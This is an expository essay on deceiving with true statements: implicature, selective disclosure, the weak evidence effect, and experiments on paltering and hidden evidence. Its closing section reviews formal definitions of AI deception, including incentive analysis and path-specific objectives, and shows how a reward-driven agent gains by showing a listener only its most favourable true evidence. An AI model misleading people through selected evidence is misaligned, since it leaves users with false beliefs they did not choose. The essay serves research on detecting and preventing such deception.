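If both sides know that their interests conflict, a rational listener would see through an attempt to mislead by implicature, so a rational speaker wouldn't bother. Franke and colleagues describe one possible reason people still try, which is that they reason about each other only to a limited depth. A level-0 listener accepts what she hears, a level-1 speaker exploits her trust, a level-2 listener sees through him, and so on. A speaker who reasons one level deeper than a suspicious listener can mislead her by telling the truth, as the passenger to Pinsk misled Trofim. *Who's the deceiver?*, by Blazquiz-Pulido, Polonio and Bilancini, studies games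 in which players can tell the truth in order to deceive.

### When favourable evidence backfires

A suspicious listener may also lower her belief in a claim after hearing evidence for it. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. If a prosecutor calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, jurors may become more inclined to think the defendant innocent, because they expected a prosecutor with a good case to present something stronger. The listener with the urn did the same when the best of ten balls was a B. Faint praise has this effect too, as when a referee who should know a candidate well says only that the candidate has very good handwriting.

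Another possible explanation is that people compare each argument with a minimum standard and count anything weaker as evidence against the claim, whoever makes it. Barnett and colleagues argue that only the social explanation predicts that the effect depends on what the listener expects of the speaker. They tested this prediction with a game called the Stick Contest.

Two contestants can see five sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, and a judge cannot. One contestant wins if the judge decides the average length is more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides it is less. Each may show the judge one stick. Participants first looked at an example set of sticks and said which stick each contestant would show. They then played the judge, saw a stick, and marked their belief on a slider. In the weak-evidence condition, they saw either a 6-inch stick from the contestant who wanted a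 long average or a 4-inch stick from the one who wanted a short average.

Of the 723 people who completed the task and passed the attention checks, 485 had expected the contestants to show their strongest stick. In this group, weak evidence lowered the average belief in the contestant's claim to 34.7, on a scale where 50 was neutral. Among the 238 who had expected a weaker one, the average was 50.1.

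The first group moved in the right direction but probably not far enough. Suppose each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from 1 to 9. If a 6-inch stick was picked at random from the five, there is a 54% chance that their average is above 5 inches. If it is the longest of the five, the chance is less than 3%. The participants may not have been sure they were seeing the longest stick, so some caution would have been sensible. If the sticks measured 9, 8, 6, 4 and 2 inches and the contestant showed the 6 in order to seem fair, a judge who assumed it was the longest would become less confident that the average is above 5 inches, even though it is.

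The difference between the groups is the best evidence for the social explanation, but it is a correlation. Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations without manipulating them, so they can't rule out some other difference between the groups. Their comparison of mathematical models gives weaker support. A single pragmatic model fitted to everyone did no better than a model based on a minimum standard. The pragmatic model did slightly better, but only when they let it vary with the stick people had expected.

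Speakers can also adapt to suspicious listeners. When listeners aren't sure whether a speaker has an agenda, he may hold back his strongest argument to seem neutral. Some participants who expected a weaker stick may have reasoned this way.

### Do people deceive with implicatures?

Franke and colleagues tested speakers with a card game in which they could use the tutor's trick. Each participant saw two cards, one with a green border and one with a red border, and had to complete the sentence "The green card is the card where…" for a partner who couldn't see the borders and was trying to pick the green card. In two of the three conditions, participants won if the partner picked the red card. For example, if all the objects on the green card were keys but only some of those on the red card were, a participant could truthfully say that the green card was the one where "some of the objects are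 keys", which pointed to the red card.

The participants thought their partner was a person, but it was a computer program. In 18 training rounds, one version took every description literally and another always chose the opposite card. The descriptions in training used "all" and "none", so participants had to lie to beat the literal partner and tell the truth to beat the contrary one. They made the best choice 52% of the time against the literal partner and 64% of the time against the contrary one, compared with 99% when they were trying to help. Franke and colleagues suggest that describing the wrong card round after round takes more self-control than misleading a partner with the truth.

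The main analysis covers the 70 of 103 participants who had learned how their partner behaved and passed a comprehension check. They used implicatures to deceive. They used numbers, as in "five of the objects are blue", as reliably as false statements. Most used "some" and ad hoc implicatures less reliably. The exception was a smaller group who, in a separate test, expected their partner to reject sentences such as "Some trout are fish". Against the literal partner, they used all the expressions equally well.

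The results show that speakers can use implicature as a tool, but not how often it works on people, since no human listener took part. The analysis also leaves out 26 of the 64 people in the competitive conditions because they failed the training test. Some of them may have understood the game and varied their answers to hide their strategy. In two earlier experiments, human listeners were less likely to draw the implicature when they knew the speaker was uncooperative.

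Outside a game, people may prefer misleading to lying even when lying would be easy. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, gave 96 psychology students seven situations in which they had a reason to hide the truth. In one, a man comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. Across all seven situations, 37% of the answers told the whole truth, 37% were true but misleading (such as "I won $2000 playing Poker"), 15% were uninformative and 10% were lies.

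Telling his wife about the poker win may be safer for the husband than changing the subject, because it sounds like a cooperative answer and could stop her asking more. If she asks about gambling and he talks about dinner, she will probably guess that he lost, even though he has said nothing about the money.

### Reading too much into a sample

Implicatures can arise without words. Suppose a listener thinks two treasure maps are equally likely to be correct. One marks treasure on 16 squares, and the other marks it on only 4 of those squares. A pirate who knows that the larger map is correct shows her two squares with treasure, both among the 4. If she considers only whether each map allows treasure on those squares, her beliefs stay at 50% each. If she assumes that the pirate picked them at random from all the squares with treasure (and could have picked the same one twice), the likelihood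 ratio for the smaller map is (1/4)² / (1/16)², or 16, and she becomes 94% confident in the wrong map. If she thinks the pirate is choosing squares to help her, she might become even more confident in it.

Ransom and colleagues used a game of this kind with four maps, and participants played the pirate. Every hint had to be true. One choice fitted all the maps equally well, one identified the right map, and a third resembled a wrong map without excluding the right one. Some of the misleading hints also ruled out one or two wrong maps, which gave the listener real information.

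In the first experiment, 120 students made 30 choices each. They chose the uninformative hint most often, and chose the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more of the wrong maps. The experimenters also varied how many of the pirate's crew were deceivers, from one to five out of six, to give the listener more or less reason for suspicion, but this had no detectable effect. In the second experiment, they told participants whether the listener thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. The 76 people in the analysis misled far more often when they thought the listener trusted them, and otherwise preferred the uninformative hint. Participants seem to have considered the listener's suspicion only when it was obvious.

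Ransom and colleagues explain this with a model in which the listener works out the speaker's aim and the truth at the same time. When a hint looks informative, she thinks a helpful speaker chose it carefully, so she reads still more into it. If she is certain that the speaker is trying to hide the truth, the misleading hint loses its advantage.

Navarro, Ransom and colleagues (2019), in *Where the truth lies*, studied how people mislead and are misled in two experiments where nobody could lie. One group of participants adjusted their assumptions about the other person's intentions to the context and the message. They were more likely to mislead as speakers and easier to mislead as listeners. The other group was equally cautious in every situation. The result supports the prediction that a listener who relies more on a speaker's apparent intentions is more exposed when the speaker's intentions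 are bad.

### Is the false conclusion the speaker's doing?

The tutor could say that he never said anyone had failed, that the parent added that herself, and that she could have asked whether everyone passed. He could have said "some, in fact all" without contradicting himself, which shows that "not all" isn't part of what "some" means. A listener who knows that the speaker is selling something also has less reason to assume that he is cooperating.

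These points support the view that she made a mistake, but there is a strong reply. The tutor chose "some" because he expected her to draw the conclusion, and he would have had less reason to say it if he expected her to take it literally. Gröndahl and Asokan would call this implicit deception, like Alice's answer about the cafeteria. She could easily have asked a further question, but a listener has no reason to ask unless she already suspects something, and she can't question everything she hears. If she stopped drawing implicatures altogether, she would learn less from the many speakers who are trying to help.

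Speakers are also drawn to this way of misleading partly because they can deny it. According to *Truthfully Misleading*, listeners find a strongly committed speaker more persuasive but punish him more harshly if they catch him deceiving them. By saying something less informative, a speaker can play down his commitment and protect his reputation. Anne Reboul, whose work Franke and colleagues discuss, adds that people may be less vigilant about conclusions they have drawn for themselves. If so, the tutor's method works partly because the parent drew the conclusion herself, and the fact that she did seems a poor excuse for him.

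People's judgments fall between the two views and depend on the expression. In one study that Franke and colleagues describe, participants judged whether a sentence was true when its implicature was false. They counted the implicature as part of what the sentence said 53% of the time for numbers and 32% of the time for words such as "some" and "most". In another, people clearly considered it a lie to use a number with a false implicature, but placed "some" in the middle of a scale from "definitely not a lie" to "definitely a lie". Someone who has four cats and says "I have three cats" will therefore find it harder to blame the listener than someone who mentions only Laurel's present. The reason may be that "three" means "exactly three", as many linguists think, in which case the speaker has said something false.

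A speaker isn't responsible for a listener's conclusion just because he caused it. The prosecutor with one circumstantial witness causes jurors to doubt the defendant's guilt, and if the defendant is guilty, the evidence has misled them in the accuracy sense. Like the parent, they reasoned from the absence of stronger evidence. But the prosecutor wanted them to conclude the opposite and may have had no better evidence, so it would be odd to accuse him of deceiving them. The tutor, by contrast, knew that everyone had passed and avoided saying so because he wanted the parent to believe otherwise.

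A speaker who should have foreseen the listener's conclusion but didn't falls between these cases. A tutor who carelessly says "some" when he means "all" leaves the parent with the same false belief as a tutor who does it to sell a course. The parent can fairly complain that the careless tutor should have been clearer, particularly if she was relying on him for the result, but not that he set out to deceive her.

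## How do people respond to selected evidence in experiments?

In most experiments, people adjust for the speaker's selection of evidence, but not enough. They also tend to treat silence as less of a bad sign than it is. Most speakers take advantage of this by showing whatever evidence suits them, though a minority refuse to create a false impression even with true evidence.

### What do speakers choose to show?

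Farina and colleagues ran their urn experiment in 2023 with 414 students from Columbia University and New York University. Each student was either a speaker or a listener for all 30 rounds, with a new random partner each round. The speaker saw the urn's colour and N balls, and could show the listener up to K of the balls. K was 1 or 3, and N was equal to K, 10 or 50, which made six versions of the game. Each student played only one version and knew the values of K and N.

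The listener then stated her probability that the urn was red, and the speaker earned one point for each percentage point she stated. The listener could win 100 points, and her chance of winning fell as her squared error rose, so she did best by stating what she believed. After every round, both players saw the colour of the urn, all the balls the speaker could have shown, and their payoffs. The results below come from the last 15 rounds, when the students had had time to learn.

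Speakers who had no more balls than they could show revealed only about two-thirds of them. Speakers with ten or fifty to choose from showed at least 95% of the number allowed, since they could usually show a good ball in place of a bad one. If an A ball counts as 4 and a D ball as 1, a random ball averages 2.5. Speakers who showed one ball out of ten averaged 3.63, close to the 3.83 they would have got by always showing the best. Across all six versions, 24% of speakers were fully selective in every one of the last 15 rounds, and 56% were in at least 80% of them.

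Farina and colleagues also grouped speakers by how far their messages fell short of the most favourable ones available, separately for red and yellow urns. One group, which they call "deception averse", showed its best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, often showing its worst instead. This group made up 9% of speakers who could show three of ten balls and 17% of those who could show three of fifty. Their restraint lowered their earnings. With fifty balls they earned an average of 51 points a round, compared with 65 for the selective speakers, and with ten balls they earned 32, compared with 60.

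Carelessness probably doesn't explain this, because a careless speaker would fall short about equally often with both colours. These speakers also can't have been avoiding lies, because the game didn't allow any. They seem to have cared about what the listener would believe.

Some speakers with yellow urns withheld their As, which made an A from fifty balls a slightly better sign of a red urn than the theory predicts. Listeners were therefore right to trust it a little.

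### How much do listeners discount selected evidence?

When the speaker had drawn only one ball and showed an A, listeners on average put the probability of a red urn at 82%, which is the correct Bayesian answer. When the speaker had drawn fifty balls and showed an A, the average fell to 64%. The best answer, given how these speakers behaved, was about 55%, based on a line that Farina and colleagues fitted to the best possible guesses. Listeners therefore adjusted about two-thirds as much as they should have.

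Listeners' guesses were too favourable to red in all six versions, by an average of 5 to 12 percentage points. They did well with unselected evidence, guessing 5 points too high after a single ball and 3 after three. They guessed 10 to 15 points too high after complete silence and 5 to 12 points too high after selected balls. Farina and colleagues conclude that people misjudge concealed and selected evidence by similar amounts, but that selection distorts beliefs more overall because it is much more common. Speakers with only one ball stayed silent about a third of the time, while almost every message from speakers with ten or fifty balls was a selected one.

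They suggest that this pattern arises because some listeners are naive and the rest sophisticated, in the same proportions in every version. A naive listener takes the balls at face value and learns nothing from silence, while a sophisticated one allows correctly for the speaker's strategy. If naive listeners say 82% after an A from fifty balls and sophisticated ones say 55%, an average of 64% could mean either that about a third of listeners are naive or that every listener makes two-thirds of the adjustment from 82% to 55%.

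Individual answers can help separate these explanations. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports a series of experiments in which people had to learn from a set of signals, some of which were systematically missing. Some people corrected fully for the selection. Many others answered exactly as if they had ignored everything they couldn't see. This pattern fits a mix of people who correct fully and people who don't correct at all better than it fits everyone correcting partially. The 2020 version of the paper describes the mistake as using the average of the visible sample to estimate the population average.

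Suppose six critics rate a film from one to five stars, with every rating equally likely, and a news feed shows only ratings of four or five. A reader sees a four and two fives. Their average is 4.7, and a reader who stops there has neglected the selection completely. If she knows there were six critics, she can work out that the other three gave between one and three stars, or two on average, which lowers her estimate for all six to 3.3. The arithmetic is easy, but she has to remember the missing ratings.

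### Would listeners have been better off hearing nothing?

A listener can be too optimistic and still be more accurate than she was before the speaker showed her anything. Farina and colleagues measure the correlation between guesses and the colour of the urn, which isn't enough to tell whether listeners became more accurate. It shows whether guesses rise and fall with the truth, but not whether they are at the right level. Suppose a listener puts the chance of red at 99% whenever the urn is red and at 98% whenever it is yellow. Her guesses are perfectly correlated with the colour, but her average squared error is 0.48, far worse than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%.

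The article doesn't report listeners' squared errors or their earnings in each version. We can still work out some limits from the figures it does give. If half the urns are red, then

average squared error = 0.25 + s² + b² − r × s

where r is the correlation, b is how much too high the average guess is, and s is the standard deviation of the guesses, a measure of how widely they vary. Farina and colleagues give r and b but not s. Whatever s is, though, the error can't be lower than 0.25 + b² − r²/4, which is its value when s is half of r.

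| Balls shown and drawn | Average guess too high by | Correlation with the colour | Error of an ideal listener facing these speakers | Lowest possible error of the actual listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 6.6 points | 0.31 | 0.197 | 0.230 |
| 1 of 10 | 11.7 points | 0.26 | 0.204 | 0.247 |
| 1 of 50 | 10.0 points | 0.23 | 0.214 | 0.247 |
| 3 of 3 | 5.2 points | 0.59 | 0.117 | 0.166 |
| 3 of 10 | 5.3 points | 0.62 | 0.082 | 0.157 |
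| 3 of 50 | 12.1 points | 0.15 | 0.212 | 0.259 |

Listeners who saw three balls out of fifty must have done worse than they would have by ignoring the speaker and always saying 50%, provided that close to half the urns in those rounds were red. Everything they saw was true, they knew how many balls the speaker had drawn, and they had already played 15 rounds with full feedback. The same messages would have made an ideal listener more accurate.

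These listeners may have done so badly because three As seem to be much stronger evidence than one. Taken at face value, three As raise the probability of a red urn to 98.9%. But a speaker with fifty balls can find three As in 89% of yellow urns, so an informed listener who expects the speaker to show the best three would put the probability of a red urn at 53%.

In contrast, listeners who saw three balls out of three or out of ten were clearly more accurate than they would have been with no evidence, since the formula gives an error below 0.25 for any realistic spread of guesses. The figures don't show whether those who saw one ball also gained accuracy. Those who saw one ball out of fifty did so only if the standard deviation of their guesses was less than about 17 points. That would be fairly narrow for 36 people guessing on a scale from 0 to 100, so they may well have lost accuracy too.

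Degan, Li and Xie (2019), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, report what listeners gained. In their experiment, a project consisted of two bins, each equally likely to hold 50 red balls or 50 blue ones. A listener could approve the project and receive a point for every red ball, or reject it and receive a guaranteed 10, 40 or 70 points. The speaker, who wanted her to approve, first opened one of the bins for her. In the first half of each session, he picked it blindly. In the second half, he had secretly learned the colour of one bin, so he could open that one if it was red and the other if it was blue. The 18 human speakers used this strategy 84% of the time.

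A red bin is weaker evidence when the speaker chooses it deliberately than when he picks it blindly. After a blind pick, the other bin is as likely to be red as blue, and the project is worth 75 points on average. A selective speaker shows a red bin unless both are blue, so the other bin is red one time in three and the project is worth about 67 points on average. A listener who could take a sure 70 points instead should therefore approve the project after a blind pick but not after a selective one. When the speakers were human, 51% approved after a blind pick and 46% after a selective one, so listeners hardly adjusted for the selection.

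The table gives average payoffs for all listeners, calculated from how often they approved and how common each colour was. The payoffs from ignoring the speaker and from perfect play follow from the rules.

| Sure income | Ignoring the speaker | Actual payoff, blindly chosen bin | Actual payoff, selected bin | Perfect play, selected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 46.2 | 48.2 | 52.5 |
| 40 | 50 | 54.2 | 57.3 | 60 |
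| 70 | 70 | 69.9 | 68.4 | 70 |

Selection helped the listeners with incomes of 10 and 40 and harmed those with 70. It helps a listener with 40 because she wants to approve unless both bins are blue, and a selective speaker shows her a blue bin only when both are. She would learn less from an impartial speaker, who might show her the one blue bin in a project worth approving. *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), the published article, also concludes that listeners don't allow enough for selection but may still benefit from it.

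Listeners with incomes of 10 or 70 would have done better to ignore the speaker. But this was also true when he picked the bin blindly, so selection can't be the only cause. Some of these listeners may have disliked risk. The blind rounds always came first, so practice may account for part of the improvement between the two halves. Farina and colleagues name one other experiment that compares strategic with random selection, reported in a 2019 working paper by Brown and Fragiadakis, *Benign vs. Self-Serving Information Reduction*.

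### What do listeners make of silence?

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested whether suspicion of silence leads speakers to disclose even unfavorable information, with 324 people at Harvard Business School's laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, the speaker saw a number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The listener then guessed the number, earning more for a more accurate guess, while the speaker earned more for a higher guess.

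Speakers reported more than 90% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. With complete unravelling, they would have reported every 2, and listeners would have guessed 1 when a speaker stayed silent. But in the two versions without feedback, listeners who heard nothing guessed 2.2 or 2.3 on average, so a speaker with a 2 did better by staying silent.

Jin and colleagues attributed the mistake to listeners' beliefs about speakers. After the 45 rounds, listeners estimated that speakers had reported only 27% to 32% of 2s, depending on the version. They therefore overestimated how likely a silent speaker was to have a 2, and their guesses were broadly in line with that belief. In the terms used here, they updated sensibly on the wrong selection rule. Speakers' beliefs about how listeners would react were right on average. Even people who took both roles could be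 shrewd as speakers but naive as listeners.

This mistake cost listeners money, but it didn't leave them worse informed than they started. In another test, with 84 people and numbers from 1 to 10, listeners guessed 3.4 on average when the speaker said nothing, while the hidden numbers averaged 2.6. Someone who knew nothing about the speaker would have guessed 5.5, so the listeners' average guess was about 70% of the way from there to the right answer, much like that of listeners who saw an A from fifty balls. In all versions, listeners lost between 9% and 13% of their possible payoff compared with the best guesses available to them.

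Estate agents and employers usually have more than one thing to disclose, and an omission might be more noticeable when the speaker has revealed something else. For example, a job applicant who gives an employer only one of two test scores may draw attention to the other. In *Hiding a Flaw?*, Farina and Leccese (2025) tested this idea by giving some speakers one number from 1 to 5 and others two, and letting them reveal or hide each number. Speakers with two numbers revealed 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 16.5% for speakers with one.

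But listeners became no more suspicious. In both versions their average guess for a hidden number was close to 3, which is what they would have guessed if they had inferred nothing from the silence. When Farina and Leccese asked about beliefs, speakers with two numbers expected listeners to be more sceptical, which explains why they revealed more. Listeners' own beliefs had hardly changed, so they received more information only because speakers overestimated their scepticism. It is unclear why these listeners were so much more trusting than those in the earlier experiment, which had a very similar design. The difference suggests that the 70% figure shouldn't be generalised.

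### Paltering in negotiations

The urn game leaves out much of what makes paltering tempting or risky outside a laboratory. The listener can't ask a question or walk away, and the speaker has no reputation to lose. In the two pilot studies and six experiments reported in *Artful Paltering*, Rogers and colleagues found that paltering is common in negotiations and that many negotiators would rather palter than state something false.

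Negotiators who paltered, or misled with true statements, tended to get a larger share of the value at stake than those who told the whole truth. But they were more likely to end without a deal, and they damaged their reputations when the other side found out. The students in the urn game had less to lose than a speaker who will meet the same person again, because they had a new partner each round.

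People who had paltered pointed out that their statements were true, while their targets focused on the false impression and felt deceived. Targets judged a palter especially harshly when it answered a direct question. For example, if an estate agent mentions unprompted that a flat has thick walls, a customer who later discovers that the neighbours are noisy may feel that she should have asked about them. But if she had asked about the neighbours and the agent had replied that the walls were thick, he would have used her question to mislead her.

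These judgments are evidence about blame, not about how wrong the targets' beliefs were. A negotiator can resent a palter that barely changed her mind, or fail to notice one that harmed her greatly.

### What helps listeners?

Listeners improve with prompt feedback when the lesson is simple. In one version of their game, Jin and colleagues told both players the secret number after every round. Listeners who learned that they had guessed too high when the other player stayed silent guessed lower the next time it happened, and by the last 15 rounds they had almost stopped overestimating hidden numbers. Without feedback, 45 rounds of practice made little difference, even for people who kept switching roles.

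General statistics didn't work as well. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed some participants how often speakers in their session had reported each number, which was enough to work out the average hidden number. Their guesses after silence didn't improve in five further rounds. Multiplying the payoffs by ten didn't help either, and listeners still lost about the same percentage.

Feedback is less effective when evidence is noisy. The students in the urn experiment received full feedback after every round, and many grew more sceptical over time, but they were still too optimistic at the end. Someone who guesses 3 after a silence and learns that the hidden number was 1 can see her mistake, but someone who says 80% after an A and learns that the urn is yellow may blame bad luck, sometimes correctly. She would have to track many rounds to notice that As come from yellow urns far more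 often than she expects.

Telling listeners how the speaker selects may help more. In one session of the experiment by Degan and colleagues, robots that always followed the selective strategy replaced the human speakers. Among listeners with a sure income of 10, approval after a blue bin fell from 88% when the choice was blind to 37% when the robot selected, compared with a fall from 60% to 43% with human speakers. Listeners should have approved every time when the choice was blind and never when it was selective. Only the fall with robots was statistically significant. Part of what looks like selection neglect may therefore be reasonable doubt about whether a human speaker will be as selective as he could be. But more than a third of listeners still approved a worthless project when the robots left no room for that doubt, and a single session with 18 listeners is weak evidence.

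Knowing how much evidence the speaker had helps listeners correct for selection, but only partly. The students in the urn experiment always knew N, and they used it, since they guessed lower when it was 50. Customers and newspaper readers seldom know N, so they would have to estimate it to make even a partial correction. None of these experiments tested a plain warning that the speaker had picked his best evidence. Jin and colleagues came closest by providing statistics, and their results give little reason to expect much from a warning that doesn't tell listeners how far to adjust.

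One might also let the listener see more items or choose what to check. When the speaker had ten balls, raising the number shown from one to three lifted the correlation between guesses and colours from 0.26 to 0.62. When he had fifty, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a change that could be due to chance. Farina and colleagues' claim that showing more is always better for the listener holds for ideal listeners, but the actual ones gained nothing measurable from the two extra balls when the speaker had fifty. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) studied a game in which the speaker makes a two-part claim and only one part can be verified. Listeners did better when they could verify something, but they earned about the same whether they or the speaker chose which part.

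Governments often respond to concealment by requiring disclosure, such as the display of restaurant hygiene grades. Such rules do little when speakers have far more evidence than they can show. Farina and colleagues simulated a disclosure rule for speakers with a single ball, who would always have to show it. The correlation between listeners' guesses and the colour stayed at 0.32. It rose to 0.34 when the researchers also assumed that listeners would interpret the balls correctly on average once nobody could hide a ball.

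The benefit of mandatory disclosure is small partly because the rule would stop deception-averse speakers from withholding misleading evidence. If one of them draws an A from a yellow urn, he keeps it to himself so as not to mislead the listener, but the rule would force him to show it. Mandatory disclosure has also backfired outside the laboratory, for a different reason. Farina and colleagues cite a study which found that report cards for cardiac surgery led providers to avoid high-risk patients, and that sicker patients had worse outcomes as a result.

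### Do the results apply outside the laboratory?

There is some evidence that people make the same mistakes in markets. Jin and colleagues describe research finding that the films studios withhold from critics until release tend to be their worse ones, and that audiences don't fully allow for this. Lower-ranked business schools are less likely to display their rankings on their websites, and most restaurants don't post their hygiene grades unless they have to. These examples show that organisations select what they disclose, but they are weaker evidence about what listeners believe, because a restaurant might have other reasons for not posting its grade, and customers may not care about it.

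Selection can mislead professionals too. Degan and colleagues cite an analysis of an energy-saving programme that the company Opower first tested in randomised trials at ten sites. The savings at those sites were considerably larger than the average at the next 101. Each trial was sound, but the sites weren't typical of the places that adopted the programme later.

The size of the effect is harder to generalize beyond the experiments. Most participants were university students, who may be better than average at reasoning about probabilities. Their task was also unusually easy, because they knew the odds, the speaker's motive and how much evidence he had. Both points suggest that ordinary listeners would neglect selection more than the students did. But the students had to rely on one message from a stranger, whereas a customer viewing a flat can ask questions, consult other people and refuse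 to deal with an agent who has misled her before.

The main results don't seem to depend on one game. Farina and colleagues got similar results from a second design with more than two possible states and only two kinds of signal, and Jin and colleagues' results were similar when they doubled the range of numbers. The share of deception-averse speakers may vary more with the setting. Students lost a few dollars at most by holding back a misleading ball, whereas an estate agent who held back a misleading fact could lose his commission. People who dislike misleading others may also avoid jobs that reward it, in which case customers would meet fewer of them than listeners in the lab did.

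## How do formal definitions of AI deception represent the listener?

Formal definitions of AI deception have to include some model of the listener. Some researchers represent her beliefs as a variable in a causal diagram, some infer them from how she acts, and others give her a probability for each fact and a rule for updating it. The students in the urn experiment fell somewhere between the face-value listener and the informed one, so neither listener's updating rule describes them exactly. But researchers need some rule to apply a definition, and the same true statement can count as deceptive or harmless depending on which one they choose.

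### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram shows a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows, which show how one thing affects another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues use these diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to work out what an AI system has reason to influence. Chance nodes stand for facts about the world, such as the colour of an urn. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, and the arrows into it show what the agent can observe before choosing. A utility node stands for the reward. Each chance node has a function that determines its value from the nodes pointing to it and some random noise, but the decision node has no such function until the agent adopts a policy.

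In one example, a system recommends posts to a user and earns a reward for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinion, and both affect what the user clicks on. The user's opinion is a belief node, a chance node that represents what a person believes, and the node's function is the user's update rule.

The urn example fits a simple diagram:

colour of the urn → balls drawn → ball shown → listener's belief in red → agent's reward

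The agent sees ten balls, shows one to the listener, and earns a reward equal to her probability for red. In the diagram, the arrow into the belief node means only that the ball she is shown affects her belief. To calculate the reward, we also have to specify the function that determines her belief from that ball. The face-value listener and the informed listener have different functions, though the diagram is the same for both.

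### A reason to influence the belief

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if influencing that variable is a means to reward. To test for one, we start with the agent's best choice and change only the variable, giving it the value it would have had under some other choice d. If the expected reward changes, whichever optimal policy we started from, the incentive exists. For a belief X and a reward U, the condition is

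E[U, with X as it would be under d | what the agent sees] ≠ E[U | what the agent sees]

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to the reward. The urn diagram has such a path, but a diagram can allow an incentive that a particular agent doesn't have. If the listener ignored every ball, or if all ten balls were As, the diagram would be the same but the agent would have no reason to prefer one ball to another.

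| Agent shows the best of ten balls | Face-value listener | Informed listener |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief in red after an A | 82% | 60.5% |
| Her belief in red after a B | 56% | 0.8% |
| Her average belief, which is the agent's average reward | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Her average squared error (0.250 before) | 0.287 | 0.198 |

The face-value listener's average belief rises from 0.50 to 0.77, so the agent gains by misleading her. The informed listener's average stays at 0.50, as a Bayesian's must. Yet if the ten balls include an A and a B, showing the B instead of the A would reduce the agent's reward by 60 percentage points with the informed listener, compared with 26 with the face-value listener. The agent therefore has a stronger incentive to select evidence when facing the informed listener. If it began showing random balls while she still expected the best of ten, its average reward would fall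 from 0.50 to 0.17.

An ordinary influence diagram can't represent the listener noticing that change, because her belief depends only on the ball. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) extends the diagrams to several agents, but notes that the analysis of incentives had so far covered only one agent making one decision.

Testing for an incentive is therefore different from testing for a loss of accuracy. The agent has an incentive to select evidence with both listeners, but selection makes only the face-value listener less accurate on average. A listener can also become less accurate when the agent has no incentive to change their beliefs. Everitt and colleagues exclude side effects from their definition, so a summarising system rewarded only for brevity has no control incentive over its readers' beliefs, even if it misleads them by cutting every caveat. A tutoring system rewarded for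 how much its pupils know does have one, because it can earn the reward only by changing what they believe.

The form of the reward also matters. Suppose the agent instead makes a sale whenever the informed listener is at least 60% confident of red. If she knows she is seeing one random ball, only an A makes her that confident, and she sees one 27.5% of the time. If she knows she is seeing the best of ten, an A raises her confidence to 60.5%, and she sees one 82.4% of the time. Her average belief is 50% either way, but the agent makes about three times as many sales, using the same method the prosecutor used on the judge.

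Designers can try to remove the incentive. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action, and they suggest a person's political beliefs as an example. Their method calculates the agent's reward as if the delicate variable had the value it would have after some default action. In the urn example, the agent would then get the same reward whichever ball it showed.

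It would have no reason to pick an A or to avoid one. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such an agent may still systematically affect beliefs as a side effect. Their method is therefore safe only where unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and they call proving this an open challenge.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception in structural causal games, which are causal diagrams with several agents, each with its own decisions and rewards. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition and test it on two small games. A speaker S deceives a target T about a claim if

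- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T has a false belief about the claim, and
- S does not believe the claim.

On this account, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if the outcome was its reason for choosing its policy, that is, if it would have been willing to choose a different policy had the outcome been certain anyway.

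In the first game, a defender is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. An attacker can't see which, and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is to stand its ground if it is strong and retreat if it is weak. A weak defender does best to stand its ground too, because the attacker doesn't attack defenders that do. This behavior meets all the conditions for deception. The attacker has a false belief, because it acts as though it had seen that the defender was strong, and would have attacked if it had seen that the defender was weak. The weak defender intends the attacker to hold back, because it would have retreated if it had been sure of avoiding an attack.

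Yet the attacker is still 90% confident that the defender is strong, because weak and strong defenders alike stand their ground. Compared with silence, the weak defender's action hasn't made the attacker any less accurate. It has only withheld the retreat that would have revealed its weakness. Sahbane and colleagues reach their verdict by comparing the defender's action with an honest policy, under which it would have retreated.

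Now suppose the message is true but selected. The urn is yellow, the ten balls include an A, and the agent shows it to a listener who will bet on red if she is confident enough. The agent earns a reward if she bets. It intends the bet, because it would have been just as willing to show a random ball if she had been certain to bet anyway. It doesn't believe that the urn is red, since it would show its best ball whatever the urn's colour. An agent that hadn't seen the colour would also meet this condition, so the definition covers speakers who don't care what is true. Whether the agent deceives her then depends on how confident she has to be before she bets.

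| Confidence she needs to bet on red | Does the agent deceive a face-value listener? | Does it deceive an informed listener? |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Yes | Yes |
| 70% | Yes | No |
| 90% | No | No |

This partly answers the complaint that any threshold for belief is arbitrary, because here the stakes set the threshold. But it also means that a listener who stays 82% confident that the urn is red believes it when she faces one bet and not when she faces another.

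Low thresholds cause more trouble. Suppose an umbrella seller truthfully tells a customer that there is a 30% chance of rain. She buys a cheap umbrella to be safe, and the day stays dry. She acted as though she had observed rain and would have kept her money if she had known it would stay dry, so by this test she falsely believed that it would rain. The seller wanted the sale and didn't believe it would rain, so by this definition he deceived her, even though the forecast was accurate and she understood it. Looking at how she would act across many bets would avoid this result by revealing her probability of 30%, but someone would then have to choose a threshold again.

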